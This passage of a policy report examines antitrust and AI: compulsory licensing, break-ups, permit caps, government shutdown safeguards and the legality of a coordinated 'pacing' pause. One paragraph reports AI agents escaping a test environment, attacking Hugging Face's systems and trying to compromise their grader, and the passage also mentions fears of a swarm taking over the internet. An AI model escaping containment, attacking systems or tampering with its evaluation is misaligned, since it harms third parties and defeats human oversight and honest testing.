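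Public money meant to increase competition can also strengthen established companies. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that the US research resource could end up buying computing time from the large cloud companies. They make a similar point about the $52.7 billion that Congress committed to the American chip industry in 2022. Officials wanted at least two large groups of factories but did not commit to having two independent companies run them.

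A public cloud would also give the government more power, since officials could refuse computing time to a critical newspaper or a university they disliked. A cooperative would reduce this danger, because universities, non-profits and public bodies could own the data centre together and elect its managers. The members would have to agree on how to divide the votes, since a university that paid for 5,000 chips might not accept the same vote as one that paid for 50.

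### Compulsory licences and the Bell patents

A government can also make a dominant company share its inventions. In 1956 AT&T, which owned most of the American telephone system, settled a lawsuit over its control of the market for telephone equipment. It kept its factories and network but had to license all its existing patents, including those on the transistor, without charge.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) studied whether other inventors made use of this. Later patents cite the earlier ones they build on, so citations roughly measure follow-on innovation. The paper compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents that others owned and the settlement did not affect.

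In a 2017 working paper, Watzinger and colleagues estimated that follow-on innovation from Bell patents rose by 17%, with young and small companies accounting for most of the increase. The comparison with matched patents makes it less likely that a general boom in technology explains the result. However, the estimate relies on patent citations, which miss inventions that nobody patented.

The published study found a lasting increase, but only outside telecommunications, probably because AT&T still ran the telephone network and bought most of its equipment from its own factory. A start-up could use Bell's patents to make a better hearing aid, but would have struggled to sell a better telephone exchange.

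If a court made an AI company license its models, the effect might be similar. A medical software company could adapt a model for hospitals. A direct competitor would still need chips, and might have to rent them from the company it wanted to challenge. The licence would also lose value faster than Bell's patents did, because developers replace their leading models within months. The court would have to decide whether the licence should cover future models. If it included them, the company would have less reason to pay for training them.

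### Dividing a company

The government sued AT&T again in 1974. In 1982 the company agreed to a break-up, which took effect on 1 January 1984. AT&T kept long-distance calls, equipment and research, while seven new regional companies took over the local networks.

The regional companies no longer had a reason to favour AT&T. They had to give every long-distance company equal access, so customers could use any of them without dialling extra digits. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to little more than half in the mid-1990s. Equipment makers also gained, because the regional companies could buy from anyone.

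The break-up's effect on innovation is harder to judge. More companies could introduce new equipment and services, but Bell Labs, AT&T's research division, lost the steady income from local telephone customers that had supported its long-term research. Optical fibre and digital switching spread in the same years, so the industry would have changed a great deal anyway.

Congress replaced the settlement's restrictions with a new law in 1996, and the regional companies began to buy one another. By the end of 2006, one of them had bought three others and AT&T itself, whose name it took. Two more had become part of Verizon. A break-up without a lasting limit on mergers may therefore only delay concentration, although in this case the delay gave competitors two decades to become established.

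An AI developer would be easier to divide than an oil company in one way, because a court could give both successors a complete copy of the weights, while each refinery can go to only one. The chips, researchers and customers would be harder to divide than the weights. The successors might also behave alike because they would start with the same model, and both would have to protect the weights from theft.

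Breaking up a dominant AI developer would reduce its power, but it would not protect wages, because just as many AI instances could still run.

### Agents that work for their users

Access rules could also affect who controls the AI agents people use. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes platform agents, which serve the companies that provide them, from agent advocates, which act only for their users. An advocate might run on the user's own device or in a private, encrypted part of a cloud.

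Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a certain pair of shoes. One shop charges $75, and another charges $80 but pays the agent's owner a $4 commission. A platform agent earns more for its owner by choosing the second shop, while an advocate would choose the first. A user who leaves the platform agent after relying on it for years has to start again with one that knows nothing about their tastes.

Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to become the norm because companies such as Google and Amazon already have the users, the data and the money. For advocates to compete, they recommend several measures:

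- Regulators could forbid large platforms to block AI agents from their websites, and perhaps make them offer authorised agents a direct connection.
- Users could take their data with them when they change agents.
- Governments could pay for open-weight models and affordable computing, since a platform might not license its models to agents that take away its revenue.
- Agents could use open protocols to communicate and carry credentials that identify who is responsible for them.
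- Independent clearing houses could check transactions between agents for fraud and collusion.

These rules would weaken the companies that stand between people and what they buy or read, but would do much less to weaken the owners of chips. Websites would lose some advertising revenue, because an agent that reads a page for its user does not look at the advertisements. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that agents could make small payments for articles instead. An agent would read an article, decide whether it was worth the price, and provably forget it if it did not pay.

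The credentials and clearing houses could themselves become powerful. Kapoor and colleagues think clearing houses would not turn into new platforms because each would do only one job. But an agent they refused to serve could hardly trade, so clearing houses would need the same independence as the operator of a register of AI agents.

Kapoor and colleagues also give several reasons advocates might fail. Researchers do not yet know how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, people may prefer the convenience of a platform's own agent, and earlier attempts to decentralise the internet mostly failed. A company that starts out loyal to its users may also not stay that way. Kapoor and colleagues still see agents as a better opportunity than those earlier attempts, because a company can build an advocate without a platform's cooperation and the advocate can then work across several platforms. This is possible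 only if platforms cannot block the advocate, so the proposal depends heavily on the first rule in the list.

### Scale, foreign rivals and delay

Critics of these tools point first to lost economies of scale. If a developer were split in two, each half would have to pay to train its own models. Separating a company's cloud business from its model business does not double this cost. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the present structure also has a drawback, because investors avoid start-ups that a dominant supplier might crush.

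The smaller companies created by a break-up might also lose to foreign rivals. The history of AT&T gives this argument some support. AT&T spun off its equipment business as Lucent in 1996, and Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel ten years later. But Lucent had also made bad decisions during the internet boom, so the break-up was not the only cause of its decline.

A separation in AI would leave the same chips in the country, and a cloud company could still rent 100,000 of them to one developer for a training run. Narechania and Sitaraman add that dependence on a single supplier is itself a security risk, because one failure could affect the whole economy.

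Delay is a strong objection to break-ups through the courts. More than nine years passed between the 1974 lawsuit and the division of AT&T. If the world's computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year for nine years, it would increase more than 5,000-fold, and a plan based on the market at the start would be useless. Rules set in advance can be quicker, but companies challenge those in court too, as the railways did.

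Wider access may also be dangerous. If a law made a developer give competitors its weights, each recipient could remove the safeguards, and thieves could steal the weights from any of them. Most of the duties described here do not require sharing weights. A developer can serve every customer on equal terms through its own servers and still refuse those who want to build weapons. The danger is greatest with compulsory licences for weights and with break-ups that copy them.

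Narechania and Sitaraman argue that these duties are needed even when developers voluntarily share open-weight models, because such models still run on chips and clouds that a few companies control. A large company can also use openness to strengthen its own position. Google, for example, shares the basic code of its Android phone system, and nearly all the world's phones use either Android or Apple's system.

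### The cautious view

Meyers and Bourreau view the market much more favourably. They find strong competition among AI developers, heavy investment by new and established companies, and no clear winner. Most of the problems authorities have raised concern what companies might do later. Meyers and Bourreau conclude that authorities should be careful about intervening in advance and should usually judge companies' conduct case by case.

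There is a good argument against a blanket ban on companies favouring their own products. A cloud company that builds its model into its office software may be offering customers something useful, and other developers can still reach those customers by different routes. There is also a case for authorities to allow partnerships between cloud companies and developers, which have paid for much of the competition in models, while looking closely at exclusive terms.

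Meyers and Bourreau's argument is weaker for chips. They report the Commission's estimate that Nvidia held over 90% of the market for discrete data-centre graphics processors by value in 2024, with rising profit margins and no meaningful new competitor in recent years. They still call broad intervention premature because Google, Amazon, OpenAI and several start-ups are developing their own chips. They may be right, but their argument relies on future competition, and they admit that authorities acted too late in some older digital markets.

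Amazon, Microsoft and the French and Belgian telecommunications regulators supported the project, though CERRE says they bear no responsibility for the contents. The two companies would benefit from the advice to wait, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but does not make it wrong.

Meyers and Bourreau consider only whether markets will provide good, affordable AI. If the aim is to prevent a company from gaining lasting power over a government, waiting to impose rules is riskier, because the company might use that power to block them later.

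### Duties in force today

Separation and equal prices for all customers, the strictest tools, are still only proposals for AI. The duties that bind AI and cloud companies are mostly European and mostly about switching providers. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Duty | Law | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Charge departing cloud customers no more than the cost of switching | EU Data Act | In force, with a complete ban on charges from 12 January 2027 |
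| Limit free cloud credits to one year, without exclusivity | French law of 2024 | In force |
| Let people take their personal data to another service | EU data protection law | In force |
| Share search data with competing search engines | EU Digital Markets Act | In force for regulated search engines |
| Make Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds work with others and limit lock-in | EU Digital Markets Act | Expected, but not yet in force |
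| Separate chips, cloud computing and models | None | Proposal |

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules in advance for "gatekeepers", large companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. Amazon and Microsoft are already gatekeepers for other services, but not for cloud computing. In November 2025 the European Commission began to examine whether they should be (*Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services under the Digital Markets*, 2025). Neither company meets the usual numerical thresholds for cloud services, but in June 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that both should be gatekeepers (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026).

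On 30 November 2026, CNA reported, citing two unnamed people, that the Commission was about to confirm this. The companies would then have six months to comply, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny under EU’s tech* (2026). If the decision comes in December, the whole process will have taken about 19 months, much less time than the AT&T case.

Amazon and Microsoft together have 55% of the European cloud market, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. Amazon argues that the market is already competitive and that the Data Act covers the same issues. Microsoft objects that regulators are ignoring Google's cloud business, which the new duties would not cover.

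The designation might help AI developers less than its name suggests. Meyers and Bourreau point out that the DMA's duty to give fair access applies to app stores, search engines and social networks, but not to clouds. They also find it unclear whether the ban on favouring one's own products would cover the platforms on which cloud companies sell AI models to businesses. The Commission is separately examining whether the DMA suits cloud computing. CNA's sources expect new conditions for Amazon and Microsoft but did not describe them.

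The DMA can already apply to AI that is part of a regulated browser or operating system, and it might cover some AI agents as "virtual assistants". Its largest penalties so far are €500 million for Apple, €200 million for Meta and a total of €890 million for Google, which is roughly one day's revenue for Google's parent company.

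## Where limits on AI and competition between firms conflict

Competition rules divide AI among more owners, while replication caps and compute throttles limit the total amount of AI in use. These aims can conflict because breaking up a dominant company may speed up automation, and limiting automation may make a dominant company harder to challenge.

### Few or many owners, with and without a cap

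The earlier wage example, with sixty people and copies that cost $2 an hour to run, shows both effects.

| | No cap | A cap of ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| **One owner** | 19 copies, wage $21, profit $361 | 10 copies, wage $30, profit $280 |
| **Many competing owners** | 38 copies, wage $2, no profit | 10 copies, wage $30, profit $280 in total |

With many owners and no cap, no company dominates, but workers do worst. If a court broke up the single owner, the combined gains of workers, owners and employers would rise by about $180 an hour. But the sixty people's pay would fall from $1,260 to $120, because the single owner had been holding back copies to protect its profit.

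Competition may force employers to replace staff they would rather keep. Suppose five accountancy firms each pay people $40 an hour and charge clients $50. One firm replaces its staff with copies of an AI and charges $25. The other four lose clients until they do the same, and competition then pushes the price towards the $2 an hour that a copy costs. None of the five ends up more profitable, but a firm that refused to dismiss anyone would close. A cap on the total number of copies helps because it restrains all five firms at once.

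With one owner and a cap, wages hold up much better, but the owner controls every copy the law allows. A hospital or ministry that needs a copy has to accept the owner's terms. The cap also protects the owner from competition, since a rival cannot start up without permits and the owner has them all.

A replication cap protects both wages and the choice of supplier only if the permitted AI copies have many owners. This requires a competition rule as well as the cap, and the legislature has to keep the cap from undermining competition.

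### How a limit can protect established companies

In the example, competing owners earn nothing without a cap and $280 an hour with one. They would earn even more with a cap of 19, because they would share the $361 an hour that a single owner earns. That is the profit of a perfect cartel, with the state enforcing the limit. A company can therefore profit from a limit on copying and also sincerely fear unlimited copying.

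If the government auctioned the permits, it would receive the profit, so a company's attitude to an auction is some evidence of its motives.

Rules can also favour large companies when compliance costs the same regardless of a company's size. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, makes this objection to mandatory audits and risk assessments, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $20 million would spend all of its revenue. A law could exempt small developers, but a growing start-up would face the full cost as soon as it crossed the threshold.

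### Who gets the permits

Suppose a legislature caps the total at 100 copies. Three companies run 60, 30 and 10 copies, and a newcomer with a better model wants to run 20. The table shows possible results of four ways to distribute the permits.

| Method | Largest company | Second | Third | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past use | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Auction | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Auction, with at most 40 per owner | 40 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
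| Equal shares | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Allocating permits by past use causes the least disruption but harms competition the most, because new companies have to buy permits from competitors that would prefer to keep them out. If companies expect such a law, they have a reason to start AI copies they don't need before officials count them. The legislature could prevent this by basing the allocation on how many copies each company was running on a date before the plan was announced.

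An auction gives the newcomer a chance, but the company with the best model may not win. Suppose the newcomer could earn $1 million from 20 permits, and its arrival would lower prices and cost the largest company $1.5 million. The largest company would pay up to $1.5 million to keep those permits from the newcomer, even if it had no use for them. Requiring companies to return unused permits to the regulator would not help much, because the largest company could use them to run extra copies on trivial work. A limit on how many permits each owner can hold addresses the problem directly.

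Equal shares let the newcomer in at once, but they don't reflect how many customers each company has. The largest company would have to stop 35 copies, while the third might not need its extra 15. If companies can trade permits, the largest may end up with them again. A company could also get more shares by splitting itself up. If the largest split into four on paper, there would be seven applicants with about 14 permits each, and it would control about 57. To prevent this, the regulator would have to find out who owns each applicant.

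Shares could instead go to citizens, who would rent them to companies. In the wage example, ten permits worth $28 an hour each would bring in $280 an hour. Split among sixty people, that adds $4.67 to each person's $30 wage, for a total of $34.67, which is still less than the $40 they earned before there were copies. This method gives the profit from scarcity to the people whom the copies displace, but one company could still rent every permit.

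However permits are first allocated, newcomers need a way to get them later. If a fifth of all permits expired each year and the regulator sold them again, a newcomer could bid for 20 of the 100 without needing its rivals' agreement. But companies might hesitate to build a data centre for copies they may have to switch off in five years.

### A government that exempts itself

A regulator that can enforce a limit by stopping every company's AI can also give its own government a monopoly. Suppose private companies own 95 units of computing capacity for running AI and the government owns 5. If the government cuts private use by 90% and exempts itself, its share of the capacity in use rises from 5% to about a third. If it shuts down the companies' AI completely, its share rises to 100%.

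An agency that renews chip licences can deny a newspaper or an opposition party both new AI models and the ones they already use. An agency that can only block new models has less power, but its officials could still abuse that power by claiming that a critic's product needs more tests in order to delay it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in November 2026 that the US government should be able to block both training and releases. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). The objection identifies a real gap, which a legislature could try to fill in several ways.

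| Safeguard | Purpose | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The limit covers the government's own AI | Officials cannot run what they forbid to others | Armies keep data centres secret |
| Several bodies must agree to a shutdown | No single office can stop a company | A ruler may gradually appoint all their heads |
| A judge must approve it | The government has to produce evidence | Judges often defer to claims about national security |
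| Each order expires after 30 days | A shutdown needs repeated approval from the legislature | The ruling party may approve it every time |
| The regulator publishes each order | Voters can see whom it has stopped | The government may classify the reasons |

The rules for appointing officials matter as much as the number of officials. Suppose any three of five commissioners can order a shutdown, and one seat falls vacant each year. A president who fills every vacancy controls the commission after three years. If a seat falls vacant only every two years, gaining control takes four to six years, longer than one American presidential term.

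Requiring several bodies to agree also slows the response to a real emergency. The regulator could be allowed to stop a system for three days on its own and need the other bodies' consent to extend the stop. Three days could still be enough to disrupt an election, so the law might forbid emergency orders against news organisations and political parties.

### The call to pace the frontier

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies then signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but it did not call for a pause. The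 signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, may build AI above a certain level of capability. Its *How to pace the US frontier* argues that starting with domestic regulation may be good. Pacing can work through a compute throttle on training, but it does not limit how many copies of existing models a company runs.

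An accident in July 2026 made the issue more urgent. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and tried to compromise the program that was grading them. OpenAI then paused some of its training.

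On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons to slow down. One was this incident, which made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. The other was that AI had begun to speed up development of its own successors. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two of safety research would now greatly reduce the risk.

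The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access that its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including on how to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second step raises questions of competition law. Holland & Knight note that the limits could cover the amount of computing power used for training, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. A limit on computing power would be a compute throttle that competitors impose on one another.

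Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, supported the essay the same day. A letter dated 4 September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) had already called on the companies to negotiate something similar, a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" with independent verification.

### Pauses, promises and the White House accord

The companies decided on their actual pauses separately. In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Anthropic said no security incident had caused the delay. It also began waiting 14 days before using each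 new model in research on the next one's capabilities.

On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in which they promised to police themselves. After a meeting in early December, the White House announced the companies' deadlines, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of 2026 each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards and aim for a first review by a committee of its board. These milestones concern supervision within each company and do not limit how fast it develops AI or how much AI it runs.

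At the end of November, Amodei (2026) moved from agreements between companies to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asked for mandatory risk assessments, independent tests, evaluators inside companies, and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop its successor. He also wanted regulators to have the power to block models whose safeguards are too weak for their abilities. Under the waiting period, a company could use a new model to help build the next at most six times a year with a 60-day wait, or four times with a 90-day wait.

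One advantage of a waiting period over a cap on copies is that no one has to distribute permits. Every developer waits equally long, so small companies don't have to buy permits from large ones, but the leading company also keeps its lead.

### What US law says about an agreement to slow down

US courts judge most agreements under Section 1 of the Sherman Act by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn some kinds of agreement "per se", without hearing any justification. Agreements between competitors to produce less usually fall into the second group. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could see a coordinated pause the same way, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and sell new products.

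Safety might not be an acceptable defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled on a case against an engineers' association that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and an industry may not decide otherwise.

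Felstead compares three versions of a scheme in which developers test their models and pause when one proves dangerous:

- Each company decides for itself whether to pause. This carries little legal risk because there is no agreement, but the others may carry on.
- Each company signs a contract with the same independent auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend, although one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
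- The companies sign a binding agreement with one another. This carries the greatest risk.

The law therefore discourages the features that would make a pause work. Companies need firm commitments, inspections and penalties to trust one another, but all of these would help a plaintiff prove an unlawful agreement. A company that lost could have to pay three times the damage. State attorneys general could also sue, even if federal officials approved of the pause, so New York's lawmakers could not protect companies that followed the letter's advice.

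Some lawyers see more room for cooperation. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe ultimately increases output, and that the law protects it as an "ancillary" restraint, one that forms part of a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the companies harmed their own case by calling for a slowdown. He thinks they could have developed safety tests together and treated delayed releases as a side effect. Both views appear in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*.

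If five companies agree not to release a model until it passes a test they designed together, a better-prepared company can still release first, which it couldn't do if they had agreed to release nothing before June. The testing agreement should be easier to defend because it leaves competition in place and adds a reason to compete on safety.

Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI down, as Stan (2026) reported on 20 September in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Public agreement with an idea is weak evidence of a commitment, and US courts do not treat similar behaviour alone as proof of an agreement. Pauses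 at different times, for reasons each company gave separately, also look more like independent decisions.

### What European law says

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition. It mentions agreements to limit production or technical development, so a pact to slow AI progress would be close to its wording.

The closest European case involved carmakers that cooperated on technology for cleaning exhaust gases, then agreed not to clean them better than the law required. Clubic reports a fine of about $1 billion. The agreement not to compete in using the technology was illegal, though the cooperation on it was lawful. AI companies could reply that the carmakers withheld a cleaner product from their customers, whereas a pause would withhold a more dangerous one.

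Article 101 also allows companies to justify an agreement that meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain only indispensable restrictions, and leave substantial competition in place. A short pause after a failed safety test might meet all four. An open-ended limit on progress would have trouble meeting the last two. The companies would have to judge this for themselves, and if they were wrong, the European Commission could fine each of them up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

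In both systems, a law solves the problem better than an agreement between companies. Felstead points out that if a legislature orders every developer to stop at a certain threshold, a company that obeys is not conspiring with anyone. American companies may also lobby together for such a law, because the Supreme Court has long held that joint petitions to the government do not break the Sherman Act.

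### The request for an exemption

The companies have not all asked for the same thing. Amodei wrote that the government would have to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google and needed no waiver for that. Koenig (2026) reported on 7 October, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

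Competitors can probably discuss security flaws already, so an antitrust waiver that covered only conversations would add little. A waiver that allowed a joint slowdown would have to permit an agreement on output, the kind of agreement antitrust law restricts most strictly.

Officials from both parties were unenthusiastic. Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted barriers against challengers. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects other reactions. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, said that existing laws already deal with dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption. Lawmakers and smaller technology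 companies also had doubts, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

Woodward alluded to a 2014 statement in which the agencies said that companies could normally share technical information about cyberattacks. That statement would be a useful template for sharing information about dangerous model behaviour, but it does not cover delaying products. The Justice Department can also review a proposed arrangement in advance and say whether it intends to sue.

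In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but would welcome agency guidance. One noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that the agencies should weigh safety against competition at all, since this would open antitrust cases to every other social goal.

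Replacement guidelines on cooperation between competitors have not yet been issued. The comment period closed in May, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. One group suggested protecting joint research by companies with up to 25% of the market, a limit that would probably exclude an agreement among all the leading developers. The Justice Department announced guidance on AI on 3 December, but STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes it as advice to prosecutors on judging a company's internal controls. The guidance does not appear to cover pacing agreements.

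No exemption is known to have followed. Ya Libnan noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

### A cartel or a shared brake

Critics on the right and the left see the exemption as a way to form a cartel. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would let the leading companies cut their spending without fear of being overtaken by a more ambitious rival. It suggests that freely available models may be the real target. It also warns that a government that depends on a few AI suppliers will find them too big to fail.

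The magazine's main precedent is the National Recovery Administration of 1933, which let American industries write codes of fair competition and exempted them from antitrust law. The magazine traces the idea to General Electric's president, Gerard Swope, whose plan applied only to firms with at least 50 employees. A rule that applies only to large companies can therefore still create a cartel among them. The comparison is weaker on stated motives, because the industries openly sought higher prices, while the AI companies say they want time for safety work.

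The argument about spending fits some companies better than others. The magazine says OpenAI's losses have grown, but *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic has had two profitable quarters and is winning the race. A leader has its own reason to want a slowdown, since it would be ahead when everyone stopped. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks why the industry should regulate itself.

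Hanley and Rao (2026), writing from the left, call the exemption request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, argues that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules behind a waiver.

The companies reply that no one can slow down alone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the company often has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It calls for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for proof of adequate safeguards before each further step. It presents these limits as an addition to competition, which it says helps to prevent a concentration of power.

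The logic of this argument is sound. Suppose two developers each gain 4 if both pause and 2 if both carry on. If only one pauses, it gains 1 and the other gains 5. Each does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, so both carry on and gain 2 when they could have gained 4. A public appeal does not change these payoffs. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause for six months and collected tens of thousands of signatures, but no developer paused.

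Two petrol stations that want to keep their prices high face the same payoffs as two AI developers considering a pause. Each station gains if both charge more, but each is tempted to undercut the other. Economists therefore cannot tell a safety pact from a cartel by looking only at the companies' payoffs. They also have to look at the effect on everyone else, because drivers benefit when a petrol station breaks the agreement, whereas the public may suffer when an AI developer breaks a pause.

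That depends on whether the danger is real and whether the pause reduces it. The companies are poor judges of both questions because they profit if the answer is yes. A public body should decide when a pause begins and ends, and should choose and pay the evaluators. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, and a firm with such a contract has a reason to please its client.

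Safety cooperation can exclude competitors even without a pause. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations exclusive access to a powerful model so that they can find weaknesses in critical systems. According to an analysis cited by AI Central, this might violate the Sherman Act. Wider access would help attackers as well as competitors, so a court would have to ask whether Anthropic chose the organisations for security or commercial reasons.

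Others think the companies ask for too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example also draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence, while the standards it sets remain far too weak. On this view, the danger of a cartel matters less than the danger that AI development will not slow enough.

### Off-switches together with antitrust enforcement

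The Future of Life Institute tried to combine the two aims in March 2025, when it asked the White House for mandatory off-switches and stronger antitrust enforcement (Van Beek, 2025, *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*). An off-switch would automatically stop an advanced AI system that behaved dangerously, and only a person could restart it. The most capable systems would also have a dead man's switch, which stops a system unless someone regularly confirms that it may continue. The recommendations also include a moratorium on systems that could escape human control, including those that can replicate themselves.

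Van Beek asks the agencies to review mergers more strictly, require notice of investments in AI companies, and examine agreements between developers and large technology companies for collusion. He cites an FTC study that found five large technology companies had not reported 94 deals above the usual size threshold. This figure shows how much the agencies could miss, but it is not a count of violations because some of the deals may have been exempt.

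The two parts fit together well because an off-switch restricts what a system does, whoever owns it, while merger control restricts who owns it. Neither requires competitors to agree on output or gives established companies a stock of permits. Because the government imposes the safety rule, it avoids the legal problem with the institute's own 2023 appeal for developers to pause together.

Van Beek's plan does not protect wages. A million well-behaved copies of an AI would never trigger an off-switch, and stronger competition would encourage companies to run more of them. Van Beek asks the Secretary of Labor to track the jobs that AI replaces and to develop a plan to reduce the harm, but proposes no limit on the number of copies.

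It also gives the government a great deal of power. Van Beek wants BIS to set up a system of regular licence renewals, much like the metered licences described earlier, for large chip clusters that run the most sensitive models. The proposal presents AI as a threat to the presidency and describes measures to stop foreign adversaries from evading the licences, but it includes no comparable protection against a president who refuses to renew a domestic opponent's licence. Congress could reduce that danger by putting an independent commission in charge of renewals and requiring them for the government's own chips.
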